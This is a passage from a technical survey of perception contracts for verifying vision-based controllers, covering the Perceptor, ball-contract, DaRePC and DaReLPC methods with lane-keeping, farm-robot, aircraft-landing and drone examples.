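Consider the running example without glare, restricted to vehicles with a true offset $x$ between 0.4 and 0.8. The invariant requires that the offset never grows, so $|x - 0.5y| \le |x|$, where $y$ is the estimate. Suppose the recorded estimates run from 0.3 to 0.9 and the learner places each threshold halfway between the nearest positive and negative examples.

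| Round | Candidate contract | Pair $(x,y)$ from the solver | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every estimate | $(0.5, -1)$ | 1.0 |
| 2 | $y \ge -0.35$ | $(0.5, -0.3)$ | 0.65 |
| 3 | $y \ge 0$ | $(0.5, 3)$ | $-1.0$ |
| 4 | $0 \le y \le 1.95$ | $(0.4, 1.9)$ | $-0.55$ |
| 5 | $0 \le y \le 1.4$ | none | |

In round 1 all the examples are positive, so the tree has nothing to separate and admits every estimate. The solver finds that a vehicle at 0.5 with the estimate $-1$ would steer the wrong way and end up at 1.0. The learner then sets the threshold for round 2 at $-0.35$, halfway between $-1$ and the lowest recorded estimate, 0.3. By round 5 every admitted estimate moves the vehicle closer to the centre, and the search ends.

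The final contract is wider than the recorded data because the learner tightens it only where a counterexample requires it. The extra width helps with unseen images. The recorded estimates for these vehicles covered only 0.3 to 0.9, but the module can return anything from 0.2 to 1.0, and the contract contains that whole range. Whether the refinement always ends depends on which formulas the learner can propose.

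Real contracts are less tidy. In one of the published examples, a car is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the lane centre and points slightly towards it. Write $a$ for its true offset in metres and $\theta$ for its true heading in radians, with hats for the estimates, and let $U = (a-\hat a)+(\theta-\hat\theta)$. The contract admits an estimate in either of two cases:

$$U < 0.163 \ \text{ and }\ \theta-\hat\theta < 0.132,$$

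$$0.163 \le U < 0.415 \ \text{ and }\ a+\theta+\hat\theta \ge 0.859.$$

A positive $U$ generally means that the module places the car too near the centre or reports its heading as too steep towards the centre, and both mistakes make the controller steer too little. The contract limits these errors but not errors in the other direction. If the module greatly exaggerates the offset, the controller turns the wheel as far as it will go, which still brings the car closer to the centre within one 0.05-second step. The second case allows a larger error, but when the heading estimate is accurate, it applies only to cars more than about a metre from the centre. Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such a contract by hand, even with all the images available.

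### Relaxing the invariant near the lane centre

For lane keeping, Astorga and colleagues derive the invariant from a function that measures how far the car is from the ideal position and heading:

$$V(a,\theta)=\sqrt{a^2+\theta^2}.$$

The strict invariant requires that $V$ never increases. They relax it with a threshold $\rho$:

$$V(\text{next}) \le \max\bigl(V(\text{now}),\rho\bigr).$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the strict version. With a positive $\rho$, a car that is close to ideal may move slightly further from it, as long as $V$ stays below $\rho$.

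The strict version fails near the centre because a small error can put the vehicle's estimated position on the wrong side of the line. In the running example, with $V=|x|$ and $\rho=0$, the contract permits only estimates between 0 and 0.2 for a vehicle at $x=0.05$, but the module can return anything from $-0.15$ to 0.25. With $\rho=0.2$, the permitted range is $-0.3$ to 0.5, which covers every estimate the module can return.

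Hsieh and colleagues tested this explanation in 2021 by changing the measure $V$. When $V$ was the offset alone, their contracts failed in a band along the lane centre. When $V$ combined heading and offset into a single steering error, they failed along a diagonal where the two cancel out. When $V$ was the length of the heading-offset vector, they failed around the point where both are zero. In each case the contracts failed where $V$ is close to zero, as expected if the strict invariant were the cause.

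The relaxed invariant is still strong enough to prove safety. For any $c \ge \rho$, no step leaves the set of states with $V \le c$, so each of these sets is an inductive invariant. In the lane-tracking study, cars start at most 1.2 m from the centre and at most 15 degrees off the lane direction, so $V$ is initially at most 1.23. If the contract holds throughout, the car stays within 1.23 m of the centre, inside the lane edge at 2 m.

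Astorga and colleagues chose a generous $\rho = 1$ for their experiments, which relaxes the contract at offsets of up to about a metre, although they describe the relaxation as applying only near the centre. A car at 2.8 m/s moves at most 0.14 m in one step and can turn by about 0.05 radians, so $V$ rises by at most 0.15. Within 0.6 m of the centre, $V$ starts at 0.66 or less and can't reach 1 in a single step whatever the module outputs, so every estimate satisfies the contract. A long run of bad estimates could still turn the car by up to one radian without breaking the invariant. The study covers headings only up to 0.26 radians, so its contracts do not yet join into one safe region.

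### The lane-tracking and crop-row experiments

The first study uses a simulation of the lane-keeping car that Hsieh and colleagues studied. Astorga and colleagues generated 24,144 images on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the states into 40 cells by offset and heading and searched for a separate contract in each. The second study uses a small farm robot that drives between rows of crops 0.76 m apart and estimates its position with a different network. It uses 7,733 images from five simulated fields and divides the states into 25 cells.

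A cell is safe if every training image in it preserves the invariant, and unsafe otherwise. The contract must contain all the training pairs in safe cells, but only the positive ones in unsafe cells.

They also compared two sets of features for the decision tree. The 2D version uses only the errors in distance and heading. The 4D version uses the true values and the estimates separately, so a contract can allow different errors at different places within the same cell. In both versions the tree can also use sums and differences of the features.

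| System and invariant | Features | Safe cells with a contract | Unsafe cells with a contract | Average rounds, safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s, $\rho=0$ | 2D | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 15.8 / 11.2 |
| | 4D | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 31.0 / 29.0 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, $\rho=1$ | 2D | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 5.7 / 10.5 |
| | 4D | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 8.3 / 11.4 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, $\rho=1$ | 2D | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 9.5 / 27.5 |
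| | 4D | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 14.9 / 29.5 |
| Farm robot, $\rho=1$ | 2D | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 4.2 / 61.5 |
| | 4D | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 | 3.2 / 45.8 |

Relaxing the invariant made the biggest difference. It raised the number of safe cells from 22 to 30 and cut the average search time in a safe cell from 577 to 72 seconds with 2D features and from 1,035 to 97 seconds with 4D features. Much of this gain comes from cells where the relaxed invariant places no requirement on perception. These are the 20 of the 40 cells that lie within 0.6 m of the centre, and all of them are safe. The other 20 cells are the informative ones, of which ten are safe and ten unsafe.

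The farm robot's safe cells are even easier. With 4D features, the 14 searches took 3.21 rounds on average and at most 32, so one cell must have taken 32 rounds and each of the other 13 must have taken one. The 2D results imply the same split, with 46 rounds in the one hard cell. A tree trained only on positive examples accepts every estimate, and this was presumably the first candidate contract in those 13 cells.

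The paper's text on the car experiments reports success in all 30 safe cells with 4D features at both speed settings, but the results table lists 26 at constant speed. The lower figure is probably right, because a later comparison in the paper counts 33 contracts for the 40 cells, which is 26 plus 7. Perceptor found a contract for each of the 30 safe cells in the variable-speed experiment, and a contract that works at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s also works at the constant speed of 2.8 m/s. So unless some of the variable-speed contracts are wrong, Perceptor missed contracts for the other four cells that its formulas could express.

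The 4D features helped most in the robot's unsafe cells, where the number of contracts rose from 4 to 11. A contract on the error alone must allow the same errors throughout a cell. In the running example with glare, an error of $-0.5$ is safe at $x = 0.8$, where the vehicle moves to 0.65, but at $x = 0.4$ the vehicle moves away from the centre, to 0.45. If the training images include the safe case, no contract on the error alone can contain it and still preserve the invariant. With the true offset as an added feature, a contract can allow the error at $x = 0.8$ and exclude it at $x = 0.4$.

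To test the contracts on new images, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds with the car and 400 runs of 10 seconds with the robot. They measured precision, defined as the percentage of pairs that the contract classifies correctly by admitting those that preserve the invariant and rejecting those that don't. With the relaxed invariant, precision for the car was 99.9% in safe cells with either feature set. In unsafe cells it was 79.6% with 2D features and 88.6% with 4D. With the strict invariant, precision for the car was between 90% and 92%, except in unsafe cells with 4D features, where it was 53.6%. For the robot, precision was 100% in safe cells. In unsafe cells it was 83.3% with 2D features and 99.5% with 4D.

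These precision percentages measure how well the contract's boundary matches the true boundary between safe and unsafe estimates, not how often the module conforms to the contract. If the module returns a dangerous estimate and the contract rejects it, the pair counts as a success even though the module has violated the contract. If every estimate broke the invariant, a contract that rejected them all would have 100% precision. Precision matters if engineers use the contract to monitor the module. Checking a pair takes about 0.003 seconds but requires the true state, so such monitoring works only where there are extra sensors.

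### Cells where the module already fails

In an unsafe cell, the module breaks the invariant on at least one training image. Astorga and colleagues report that in most of the unsafe cells remaining after the relaxation, the car is far from the lane centre and pointing away from it. The camera then faces away from the lane, the network often fails, and the controller drives the car off the road.

Perceptor can still find a contract in such a cell because it labels pairs by their effect on the invariant. If an engineer had recorded the running example's estimate of $-1.2$ at the lane edge, Perceptor would label the pair negative from the start, so it would never have both labels. The learner would exclude the pair, the solver would accept the resulting contract, and the cell would count as a success.

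The contract in that cell satisfies correctness but not conformance, and the evidence against conformance is in the training set. Astorga and colleagues allow this because they define a perception contract as any formula that preserves the invariant, and their safety theorem separately requires the module to satisfy it. Miao and colleagues include conformance in the definition, so they wouldn't count the formula as a contract for this module. The car isn't safe in that cell under either definition. The "10 of 10" for the car's unsafe cells means that Perceptor could describe the estimates that would have been safe.

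Engineers can use that description to see which estimates a better module would have to produce there, and testers can use it as a precise target, for instance by generating images that push the module outside the contract.

### Contracts accepted without a proof

The other weakness is that the solver, Gurobi, approximates trigonometric functions and works with rounded numbers, so it sometimes returns a pair that the candidate contract already excludes, which gives the learner no new information. Perceptor therefore checks each pair with a second solver, Z3, and discards those that aren't real counterexamples to the formula.

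If Gurobi returns only such pairs, Perceptor accepts the contract without a proof. Z3 has shown that these pairs are harmless, but neither solver has shown that no harmful pairs exist. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge the missing proof and suggest stronger verification tools as future work, but they do not report how many of their contracts Perceptor accepted this way.

Any violations the check misses are probably small, because the approximation errors are small, but they can add up over many steps. If $V$ could rise by 0.001 in each step of 0.05 seconds, a car that started 1.2 m from the centre could reach the lane edge in 40 seconds. One remedy would be to check a slightly stronger invariant, with a margin larger than the solver's error. If that check succeeds, small numerical errors no longer matter.

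### Building the requirement into the contract

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, came out a year before Perceptor and computes contracts without rounds of learning. It also divides the states into cells. In each cell the contract is a ball of estimates whose centre and radius come from different sources.

Linear regression on recorded estimates gives the centre. If the module tends to place the car too far left in some cell, the centre shifts left with it. The safety requirement gives the radius. Write $c(x)$ for the centre of the ball at state $x$. Gurobi solves

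$$r^* = \min_{x,\,y}\ \lVert y - c(x)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,y)\notin I,$$

where $x$ ranges over the cell and $y$ over all possible estimates. The minimum $r^*$ is the distance to the nearest estimate that would break the invariant, so any ball with a smaller radius contains only safe estimates. In the running example with the strict invariant, an unbiased module and offsets between 0.4 and 0.8, the nearest unsafe estimate is just below zero for a vehicle at 0.4. The radius is therefore just under 0.4 throughout the cell.

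This construction handles numerical error more carefully than Perceptor does. Gurobi bounds how far its answer may be from the true minimum, and Hsieh and colleagues subtract that bound from the radius, so a larger possible error gives a smaller contract. They then check the invariant again with CBMC, as in their 2021 work.

Conformance is not guaranteed, since the module's estimates may be more spread out than the ball allows. Hsieh and colleagues measure this directly. Their precision is the fraction of test estimates that fall inside the ball, so a dangerous estimate lowers it, whereas in Perceptor's tests a rejected dangerous estimate counts as correct. If $\hat p$ is the fraction observed in $N$ independent test images and $p$ is the true probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

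$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 300 images and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.062, but this guarantee applies to each cell separately. For all 40 cells of the coarsest grid to satisfy the bound at once with 90% probability, the margin would have to be about 0.10.

Several of the 160 cells in the finest grid had a precision above 90%. That is high for such a simple contract but a weak basis for a proof, because the controller runs ten times a second. If one estimate in ten fell outside the ball, the car would leave the conditions of the proof about once a second. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as a probability of safety, because the test images come from a uniform sample of states and conditions, unlike the situations met in real driving.

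In another test, they replaced LaneNet's output with randomly chosen points from the coarsest contract and compared 50 three-second simulations with those using LaneNet. The average tracking errors were close. This is only mild support, because averages don't show the rare estimates outside the contract.

Near the lane centre, the safe radius shrinks to zero under the strict invariant, so the balls were useless there. If the regression centre was unsafe, the contract was empty and its precision was zero. Hsieh and colleagues instead required that $V$ stay below 1.27. The failures near the centre disappeared, but those in two corners of the grid, where the states are genuinely unsafe, remained.

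Astorga and colleagues compared the two methods on the car at constant speed with $\rho = 1$. The ball contracts took about 5 seconds per cell, and Perceptor's took more than 90. In safe cells the balls contained 94.7% of the positive training pairs on average and 64.2% in the worst cell, while Perceptor's contracts contained nearly all of them everywhere. In unsafe cells the balls contained about half on average and none in the worst cell. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so one nearby unsafe estimate limits it in all directions. The contract for a car left of centre sets no limit on exaggerated offsets, but a ball has to exclude the largest ones.

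Smaller cells reduce this loss. The worst state in a cell limits its radius, and after a split that state no longer limits the states in the other part. In the running example, dividing the offsets at 0.6 raises the radius in the outer half from 0.4 to 0.6. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables, so Hsieh and colleagues also tried a grid of nested bands of $V$, whose number doesn't depend on how many variables there are. This grid showed the same pattern of failures.

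Limiting the tests to two-lane roads, instead of all three road types, also raised precision without changing any contract. The module's estimates varied less, and more of them fell inside the same balls.

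## Shrinking the set of environments until the reachable set is safe

Excluding environments can help when tightening the perception contract can't. If a module returns dangerous estimates under certain lighting conditions, an engineer can exclude those conditions from the safety claim and prove the narrower claim. The hard part is deciding which environments to exclude.

DaRePC ("data and requirement guided perception contract") makes this choice automatically. Li, Yang and colleagues designed it for systems with an identifiable nominal environment, such as clear daylight, where the machine works from at least one starting state. The algorithm begins with the full range of environments and removes some whenever the safety check fails, but always keeps the nominal one. Mitra and colleagues note in their survey that the shrinking is guaranteed to converge only if it keeps at least one environment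 in which the system is safe.

### The algorithm step by step

DaRePC takes a set $X_0$ of initial states, a set $E_0$ of environments, the nominal environment $e_d$, the requirement $R$ and the perception module. It keeps a current set of environments $\tilde E$ and a queue of cells, which are sets of initial states still to be checked.

1. Start with everything. Set $\tilde E = E_0$ and put the whole of $X_0$ in the queue as a single cell.
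2. Fit a contract. Draw states from $\tilde X$ and environments from $\tilde E$, run the module on each pair, and record the estimates. Then fit the ball $M(x)$ to these records, with its centre from ordinary regression and its radius from quantile regression.
3. Check a cell. Take the next cell $X_c$ from the queue and compute the reachable set of the contract loop from it, time step by time step.
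4. Respond to the result.
   - If the reachable set stays inside $R$ at every step, drop the cell and take the next one.
   - If the reachable set lies wholly outside $R$ at some step, stop and return $X_c$ and $\tilde E$ as a counterexample.
   - If part of the reachable set leaves $R$ but no step puts all of it outside, split the cell in two and put both halves in the queue. Then shrink $\tilde E$ towards $e_d$ and fit a new contract on what is left.
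5. Stop when the queue is empty, and return the current contract together with $\tilde E$.

The radius depends on the state, so the contract can be tight where the module is accurate and loose elsewhere. Its size also depends on how many of the samples it has to cover. The engineer chooses a target conformance $p_r$, a gap $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. DaRePC draws

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

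samples and sets the radius so that a fraction $p_r+\epsilon$ of them falls inside the ball. For a target of 90%, a gap of one percentage point and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to about 34,500 samples, of which 91% must fall inside. The extra point is an allowance for luck in the sampling, and it comes from the same inequality that Hsieh and colleagues used for their precision figures.

DaRePC returns a much stronger counterexample than Perceptor's solver, which returns a pair of a state and an estimate. If the contract conforms and the reachable set lies wholly outside $R$ at step $t$, every real run from $X_c$, in any environment in $\tilde E$, is outside $R$ at that step. The nominal environment is still in $\tilde E$, so the system fails there too. The algorithm stops at this point because shrinking the set of environments further could not help.

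Any of the causes of counterexamples described earlier can produce a partial exit, and DaRePC does not test which one did. Splitting the cell addresses slack in the verifier and a few bad initial states, and shrinking the environments addresses the other causes.

### The running example

Suppose that vehicles may start anywhere in the lane, that the nominal environment is no glare, and that the fitted contract matches the error bound exactly. If the contract covers glare up to $\bar e$, a vehicle at least 0.6 from the centre can move in one step to an offset of at most

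$$0.5|x| + 0.5\bigl(0.2 + 5\bar e\,(|x|-0.6)\bigr).$$

This is largest at the lane edge, where it equals $0.6+\bar e$. A vehicle less than 0.6 from the centre moves to at most 0.4 from it. The contract loop therefore keeps every vehicle in the lane exactly when $\bar e \le 0.4$. The lane is then an inductive invariant, so vehicles stay in it at all later steps.

DaRePC has to find this limit by trial and error. Its shrink step can take many forms, so suppose each shrink removes the brightest 0.2 of the glare range and the verifier computes reachable sets exactly.

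| Check | Cell | Glare covered | Largest offset after one step | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-1$ to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.6 | split, shrink, refit |
| 2 | $-1$ to 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 1.4 | split, shrink, refit |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 1.2 | split, shrink, refit |
| 4 | $-1$ to $-0.5$ | 0 to 0.4 | 1.0 | drop the cell |
| 5 | $-0.5$ to 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.35 | drop the cell |
| 6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.35 | drop the cell |
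| 7 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 1.0 | drop the cell |

After three refinements the queue is empty, and DaRePC returns the contract for glare up to 0.4. Splitting the cells was unnecessary in this run because the verifier was exact and would have passed the whole lane as a single cell at a glare of 0.4.

The algorithm found the exact limit only because one of the shrink steps ended there. If each shrink removed 0.25, the range would go from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the result would leave out the safe glare levels between 0.25 and 0.4. A verifier that overestimates the offset even slightly would also report a value above 1 at a glare of 0.4 and trigger another shrink.

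DaRePC never reaches its counterexample branch in this example, because without glare every vehicle in the lane moves back towards the centre. It can reach that branch if the requirement tightens with time, as it does for an aircraft descending to a runway. Suppose that the vehicle must be within 0.3 of the centre after one step. Even with perfect perception, a vehicle that starts at the lane edge is still 0.5 from the centre after that step. Once DaRePC has cut out a small cell near the edge and removed nearly all the glare, the whole reachable set for that cell lies beyond 0.3, and the algorithm returns the cell as a counterexample.

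### Which environments go

In the published experiments, the shrink step removes the environments in which the estimates are far from the true states, without using the run that failed the check. Using that run would be hard, because the contract pools the estimates from all the environments it covers, so the verifier's output contains states and estimates but no environment. To trace a violation to a particular lighting condition, an engineer would have to search the records for the conditions that produced similar estimates.

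A larger perception error can be less dangerous than a smaller one. Suppose that on a wet road the module exaggerates the offset and estimates 2.5 for a vehicle at $x = 1$. The error is 1.5, but the vehicle steers back to $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$, which is safe. In half-strength glare, the error at the same position can be $-1.2$, which is smaller in magnitude but takes the vehicle to 1.1, out of the lane. A rule that removes the environments with the largest errors first drops the wet road and keeps the glare.

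The rule still makes some sense for a ball-shaped contract, because a ball that includes a large harmless error on one side usually also includes a dangerous error on the other. Removing the wet road shrinks the ball, which may well let the proof succeed. A contract with a more flexible shape, like the decision trees that Perceptor learns, could have kept the wet road.

All cells also share the current set $\tilde E$, so a failure in one cell removes environments for every cell, including those that could have tolerated them. In the running example, a vehicle that starts within 0.5 of the centre is safe in full glare, since its offset can only fall from there. No cell in the middle of the lane ever failed a check, but the result covers those cells only up to a glare of 0.4 because cells at the edge failed. Giving each cell its own range of glare would be more informative, but DaRePC doesn't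 record this.

Slack in the verifier also makes DaRePC discard environments. The interval verifier from the earlier example needs the lane cut into quarters even without glare, so the whole lane fails its check and so does each half. DaRePC therefore shrinks the set of environments at least three times before any cell passes. The right response would have been to split the cells, so these shrinks remove glare levels unnecessarily.

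Mixing environments has the same effect. In the earlier example, separate contracts would keep both low sun and fog, but DaRePC fits a single contract to everything in $\tilde E$, so it has to drop at least one of them.

The set of environments that DaRePC returns is safe if the contract conforms, but it may not be the largest safe set. A removed environment may be dangerous, or it may be safe but have prevented the proof from succeeding.

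### A landing aircraft and a racing drone

Li, Yang and colleagues tried DaRePC on two simulated flying machines, both of which run the real perception code.

The first, AutoLand, is a vision-based landing system for airports without expensive radio guidance. A camera in the aircraft's nose takes an image, a neural network called U-Net finds particular points on the runway, and a classical geometric algorithm uses their positions in the image to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The state consists of three position variables, yaw, pitch and speed, and the perception module estimates all of them except speed. The controller follows a reference path that starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees and 10 m/s. An aircraft that leaves one of the requirement's shrinking boxes has to abandon the landing and go around.

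The environment varies in ambient light intensity, from 0.2 to 1.2, and in the angle of a spotlight that represents the sun, from $-0.1$ to 0.6 radians relative to the runway. The nominal environment has an intensity of 1 and an angle of 0. The tool Verse computes the reachable sets.

The second system, DroneRace, is a custom quadrotor that flies through a sequence of gates in a laboratory. It must stay inside a pipe-shaped region through the gates. The state has twelve variables, and the module estimates position and yaw, since onboard sensors can measure roll and pitch directly. The images come from a neural radiance field, a model trained on photographs of a real space that can render it from any viewpoint. The environment varies in fog, from none to heavy, and in ambient light, from bright to dark. The nominal environment is clear and bright.

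The drone's module is a particle filter. It keeps many guesses about the state, moves each one forward using the equations of motion, and gives more weight to those that match the latest image. Its estimate therefore depends on past images as well as the current state, which breaks the assumption that the module is a function of state and environment alone. Li, Yang and colleagues dealt with this by sampling along the reference path, so that the samples have histories like those of a real flight. As a result, the contract gives little information about a drone that has strayed from the path.

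| | AutoLand | DroneRace |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the sampled estimates | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs inside the final environment set | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The drone's conformance target is lower because its perception is highly sensitive to the environment. A safety proof provides only weak support if it assumes a contract that excludes more than a quarter of the sampled estimates, so much of the evidence for the drone's safety comes from the simulations. For AutoLand, conformance is probably higher in the simulated runs than in the samples because the runs visit a narrower range of states. This explanation is less convincing for the drone, since its samples already followed the reference path.

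The successful runs are good but not strong evidence. If AutoLand failed in one run out of ten, it would still have about a 4% chance of 30 safe runs in a row. One of the 30 runs also left the computed reachable set, which can happen only if some estimate fell outside the contract. That run stayed within $R$ because the boxes left room for the error.

The runs outside the final set show that DaRePC removed mostly unsafe environments. However, two of the ten AutoLand runs there were safe, so some landings can succeed in the removed region. Each run tests only one initial state, so those two environments may still be unsafe from other initial states.

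DroneRace also has a very small initial set, in which each position coordinate and each angle varies by only 0.02 and all velocities are zero. The safe environments form a region around clear, bright conditions, roughly as expected if perception got steadily worse with fog and darkness.

### The glare region and the failed landings

AutoLand's safe environments have a less obvious shape. DaRePC removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, which is unsurprising. It also removed a patch in the middle of the range, where the ambient light is between 0.95 and 1.1 and the sun angle is between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees). In this patch, the low-sun glare described earlier hides the runway's features from the network.

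With the sun at the same angles and the ambient light lowered to 0.4 to 0.6, perception works well because the sun makes up for the dim surroundings. An engineer who varied one factor at a time from the nominal environment would have missed this, since dim light would have looked bad and been excluded at every sun angle. The algorithm shrinks the set towards the nominal environment, but it removes small patches according to their error, so the result can keep conditions far from nominal while dropping closer ones.

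These results are for an initial set 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high. Li, Yang and colleagues also ran DaRePC on a larger set, 30 m long, 10 m wide and 40 m high, and it returned a counterexample consisting of a small cell of initial states and a set of environments. They simulated 30 landings from random states in the cell under random environments from that set, and all 30 violated the requirement.

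They report that reaching this counterexample took five splits of the initial set and eight shrinks. The published algorithm splits once and shrinks once for each failed cell, so the two counts should match. Probably five is the number of successive splits that led to this cell, and the other three shrinks came from failures in other cells.

The larger initial set contains the smaller one, for which DaRePC had already found a contract and a safe set of environments. But the algorithm stops at the first cell that fails completely, so for the larger set it returns only that cell and gives no result for the good ones. To get a safety claim from the larger set, the engineer has to remove the bad cell by hand and run the algorithm again.

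### Whether the contracts tighten

Shrinking the set of environments helps only if the refitted contract gets tighter, which isn't guaranteed. When the removed environments all shift the estimates to one side, the regression centre moves to the other side, and the new ball may extend beyond the old one even if its radius is smaller. The argument that DaRePC always terminates assumes that the contracts close in on the module's behaviour in the nominal environment. The new contract should also lie inside the old one because DaRePC doesn't recheck cells that passed earlier after a refit.

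Li, Yang and colleagues tested this on AutoLand with 80,000 samples drawn in advance and a target conformance of 85%. They discarded the samples from each removed environment and compared the contracts after zero, three and six shrinks.

| Shrinks | Samples left | Conformance on those samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 85.9% |
| 3 | 71,215 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 62,638 | 89.1% |

The contract after six shrinks lay inside the one after three, which lay inside the original, and the smallest contained the module's nominal estimates. Conformance rose slightly and stayed above the 85.8% that the target required at these sample sizes.

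This is encouraging for the first few shrinks but weaker evidence for convergence. More than three quarters of the samples remained after six shrinks, and convergence in the theory depends on the contracts continuing to tighten as the set of environments shrinks to a single point.

### Proving convergence to the path instead of safety

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps from a fixed set of initial states. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a check that has neither limit. The paper's algorithm, DaReLPC, looks for the range of environments, called an operating design domain, in which the aircraft is certain to converge to its reference path.

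The check uses a Lyapunov function, a measure $V(x)$ of how far the system is from where it should be. If $V$ keeps decreasing whenever the system is outside a target set $X^*$, the system ends up in $X^*$ or arbitrarily close to it. The function $V$ that Astorga and colleagues used for lane keeping has a similar role, and the target set corresponds to their threshold $\rho$, because $V$ need not decrease while the system is inside the set.

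A Lyapunov perception contract is a map $M$ that meets two conditions:

- Conformance. This is unchanged.
- Correctness. $V$ falls along every motion that the contract permits. The model runs in continuous time, with $\dot x = f(x,y)$, so the condition is

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,y) \le -W(x) \quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } y \in M(x),$$

where $W$ is zero on $X^*$ and positive everywhere else.

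The left-hand side is the rate at which $V$ changes when the state is $x$ and the controller acts on the estimate $y$. If both conditions hold, the real system converges to the target set, because the contract permits all of its motions.

In the running example, take $V = |x|$ and let the target set be $|x| \le 0.2$. With time in steps, the condition requires the offset to fall at every step that starts outside the target. At the lane edge, the next offset can be as large as $0.6+\bar e$, which is less than 1 only if $\bar e$ is strictly below 0.4. If $\bar e$ is exactly 0.4, a vehicle could stay on the lane edge forever. That vehicle is safe, and DaRePC accepts it, but it never converges.

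Engineers usually design the controller first, assuming perfect perception, and Li and colleagues suggest starting with the Lyapunov function $V$ from that design. DaReLPC then fits a contract to the full range of environments, using the same regression and quantile regression as DaRePC. To check the contract, it divides the states into a fine grid and uses CROWN to compute an upper bound on the rate of change of $V$ in each cell. CROWN bounds a complicated function from above and below by linear ones. If the upper bound is negative in every cell outside the target set, the contract is correct and DaReLPC returns it with the current set of environments. If not, it shrinks the set, refits the contract and checks again.

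This check has no initial set and no time horizon, so the verifier's overestimates don't build up from step to step. But $V$ has to fall everywhere in the region, including at states that an aircraft on a normal approach would never visit. Far from the path, the perception error can be too large for $V$ to fall, so the engineer supplies a region of interest $\tilde X$ and checks only there. The aircraft must then stay in $\tilde X$, which it will if it starts in a set $V \le c$ that fits inside $\tilde X$, because $V$ never rises above $c$.

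Li and colleagues tested DaReLPC on a version of AutoLand in which vision supplies only the position, while onboard sensors such as gyroscopes supply the orientation. Their Lyapunov function $V$ is half the squared position error plus a term for the errors in the three angles. The target set is $V \le 6.48$, which keeps the position error within 3.6 m, since half of $3.6^2$ is 6.48.

Outside the target set, the proof requires $V$ to fall at a rate of at least 0.001, which is very slow for a landing. An aircraft 10 m from its path, with no error in its angles, starts at $V = 50$. At the minimum rate it would take about 12 hours to reach the target set, but the approach lasts less than four minutes. The aircraft may well converge much faster, and the proof rules out drifting further from the path as measured by $V$, but it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will be within 3.6 m by the time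 it lands. The shrinking boxes in the DaRePC study do impose such a deadline.

They used two sources of images:

- Gazebo, a robotics simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in the DaRePC study.
- Google Earth imagery of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light intensity from 0.6 to 1 and a snow level from 0 to 0.4. The nominal environment is the unchanged light with no snow.

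DaReLPC found a contract and a set of environments for both. The sets were not convex, so an unacceptable condition can lie between two acceptable ones. The patch of glare that DaRePC removed had the same effect. The Google Earth result matters more for practice because the imagery shows real airports, but it covers a narrower range of conditions, and the researchers still set the light and snow levels.

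After each check, DaReLPC either returns a contract or shrinks the environments again. It never reports a counterexample, because a failed Lyapunov check doesn't rule out a safe landing, as a reachable set wholly outside $R$ would. When the check fails to show that $V$ decreases in some grid cell, the aircraft may still converge, since a different Lyapunov function might work or CROWN's bound might be loose.

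This approach works poorly when the system itself is at fault. Li and colleagues prove that DaReLPC finds a contract if the system converges in the nominal environment. If the controller can't hold the path even in perfect light, the loop keeps removing environments and refitting contracts, and the only sign of trouble is that the range of conditions keeps shrinking. The same thing happens if the controller is sound but the engineer has chosen a poor $V$ or too coarse a grid, since DaReLPC changes neither in response to a failure.

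## Removing states from the certified region

In the running example, DaRePC kept the whole lane and excluded every glare level above 0.4. An engineer who needs the vehicle to work in full glare can instead keep every glare level and exclude the outer part of the lane, where perception is worst. The proof then covers only vehicles that start near the centre.

A state can be dropped from the certified region only if the vehicle can't reach it from the states that remain. Dropping environments doesn't require this check. The vehicle's steering doesn't affect the glare, so removing strong glare only narrows the claim. But the vehicle's steering does affect its next state. Suppose the engineer drops every state beyond 0.8, because a vehicle there can leave the lane in a single step in full glare. A vehicle at 0.79 can still move to $3\times 0.79-1.4=0.97$, which is in the dropped part of the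 lane, and then leave the lane by moving to 1.51.

Whether a dropped condition can return during flight depends on how the engineer describes the environment. Li and colleagues measured the sun's angle relative to the runway, so it stays the same when the aircraft turns. If they had measured it relative to the camera, a turn could have brought back an angle they had dropped, and they would have had to prove that the aircraft never makes that turn.

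*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) shows what happens without such a proof. It studies a shield, a filter that lets a controller take only actions with a high enough estimated probability of staying safe. Some states are not themselves unsafe but have no qualifying action, and the paper calls these "stuck". The shielded controller may do anything in a stuck state, and in general there is no bound on the probability of reaching one. The paper's safety proof therefore assumes that the controller never reaches a stuck state from the initial state. For a perception contract, an engineer can prove the corresponding fact by repeatedly removing states from the certified region.

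### The iteration

Start with the requirement $R$ and keep only the states whose every contract-allowed successor stays in the current set:

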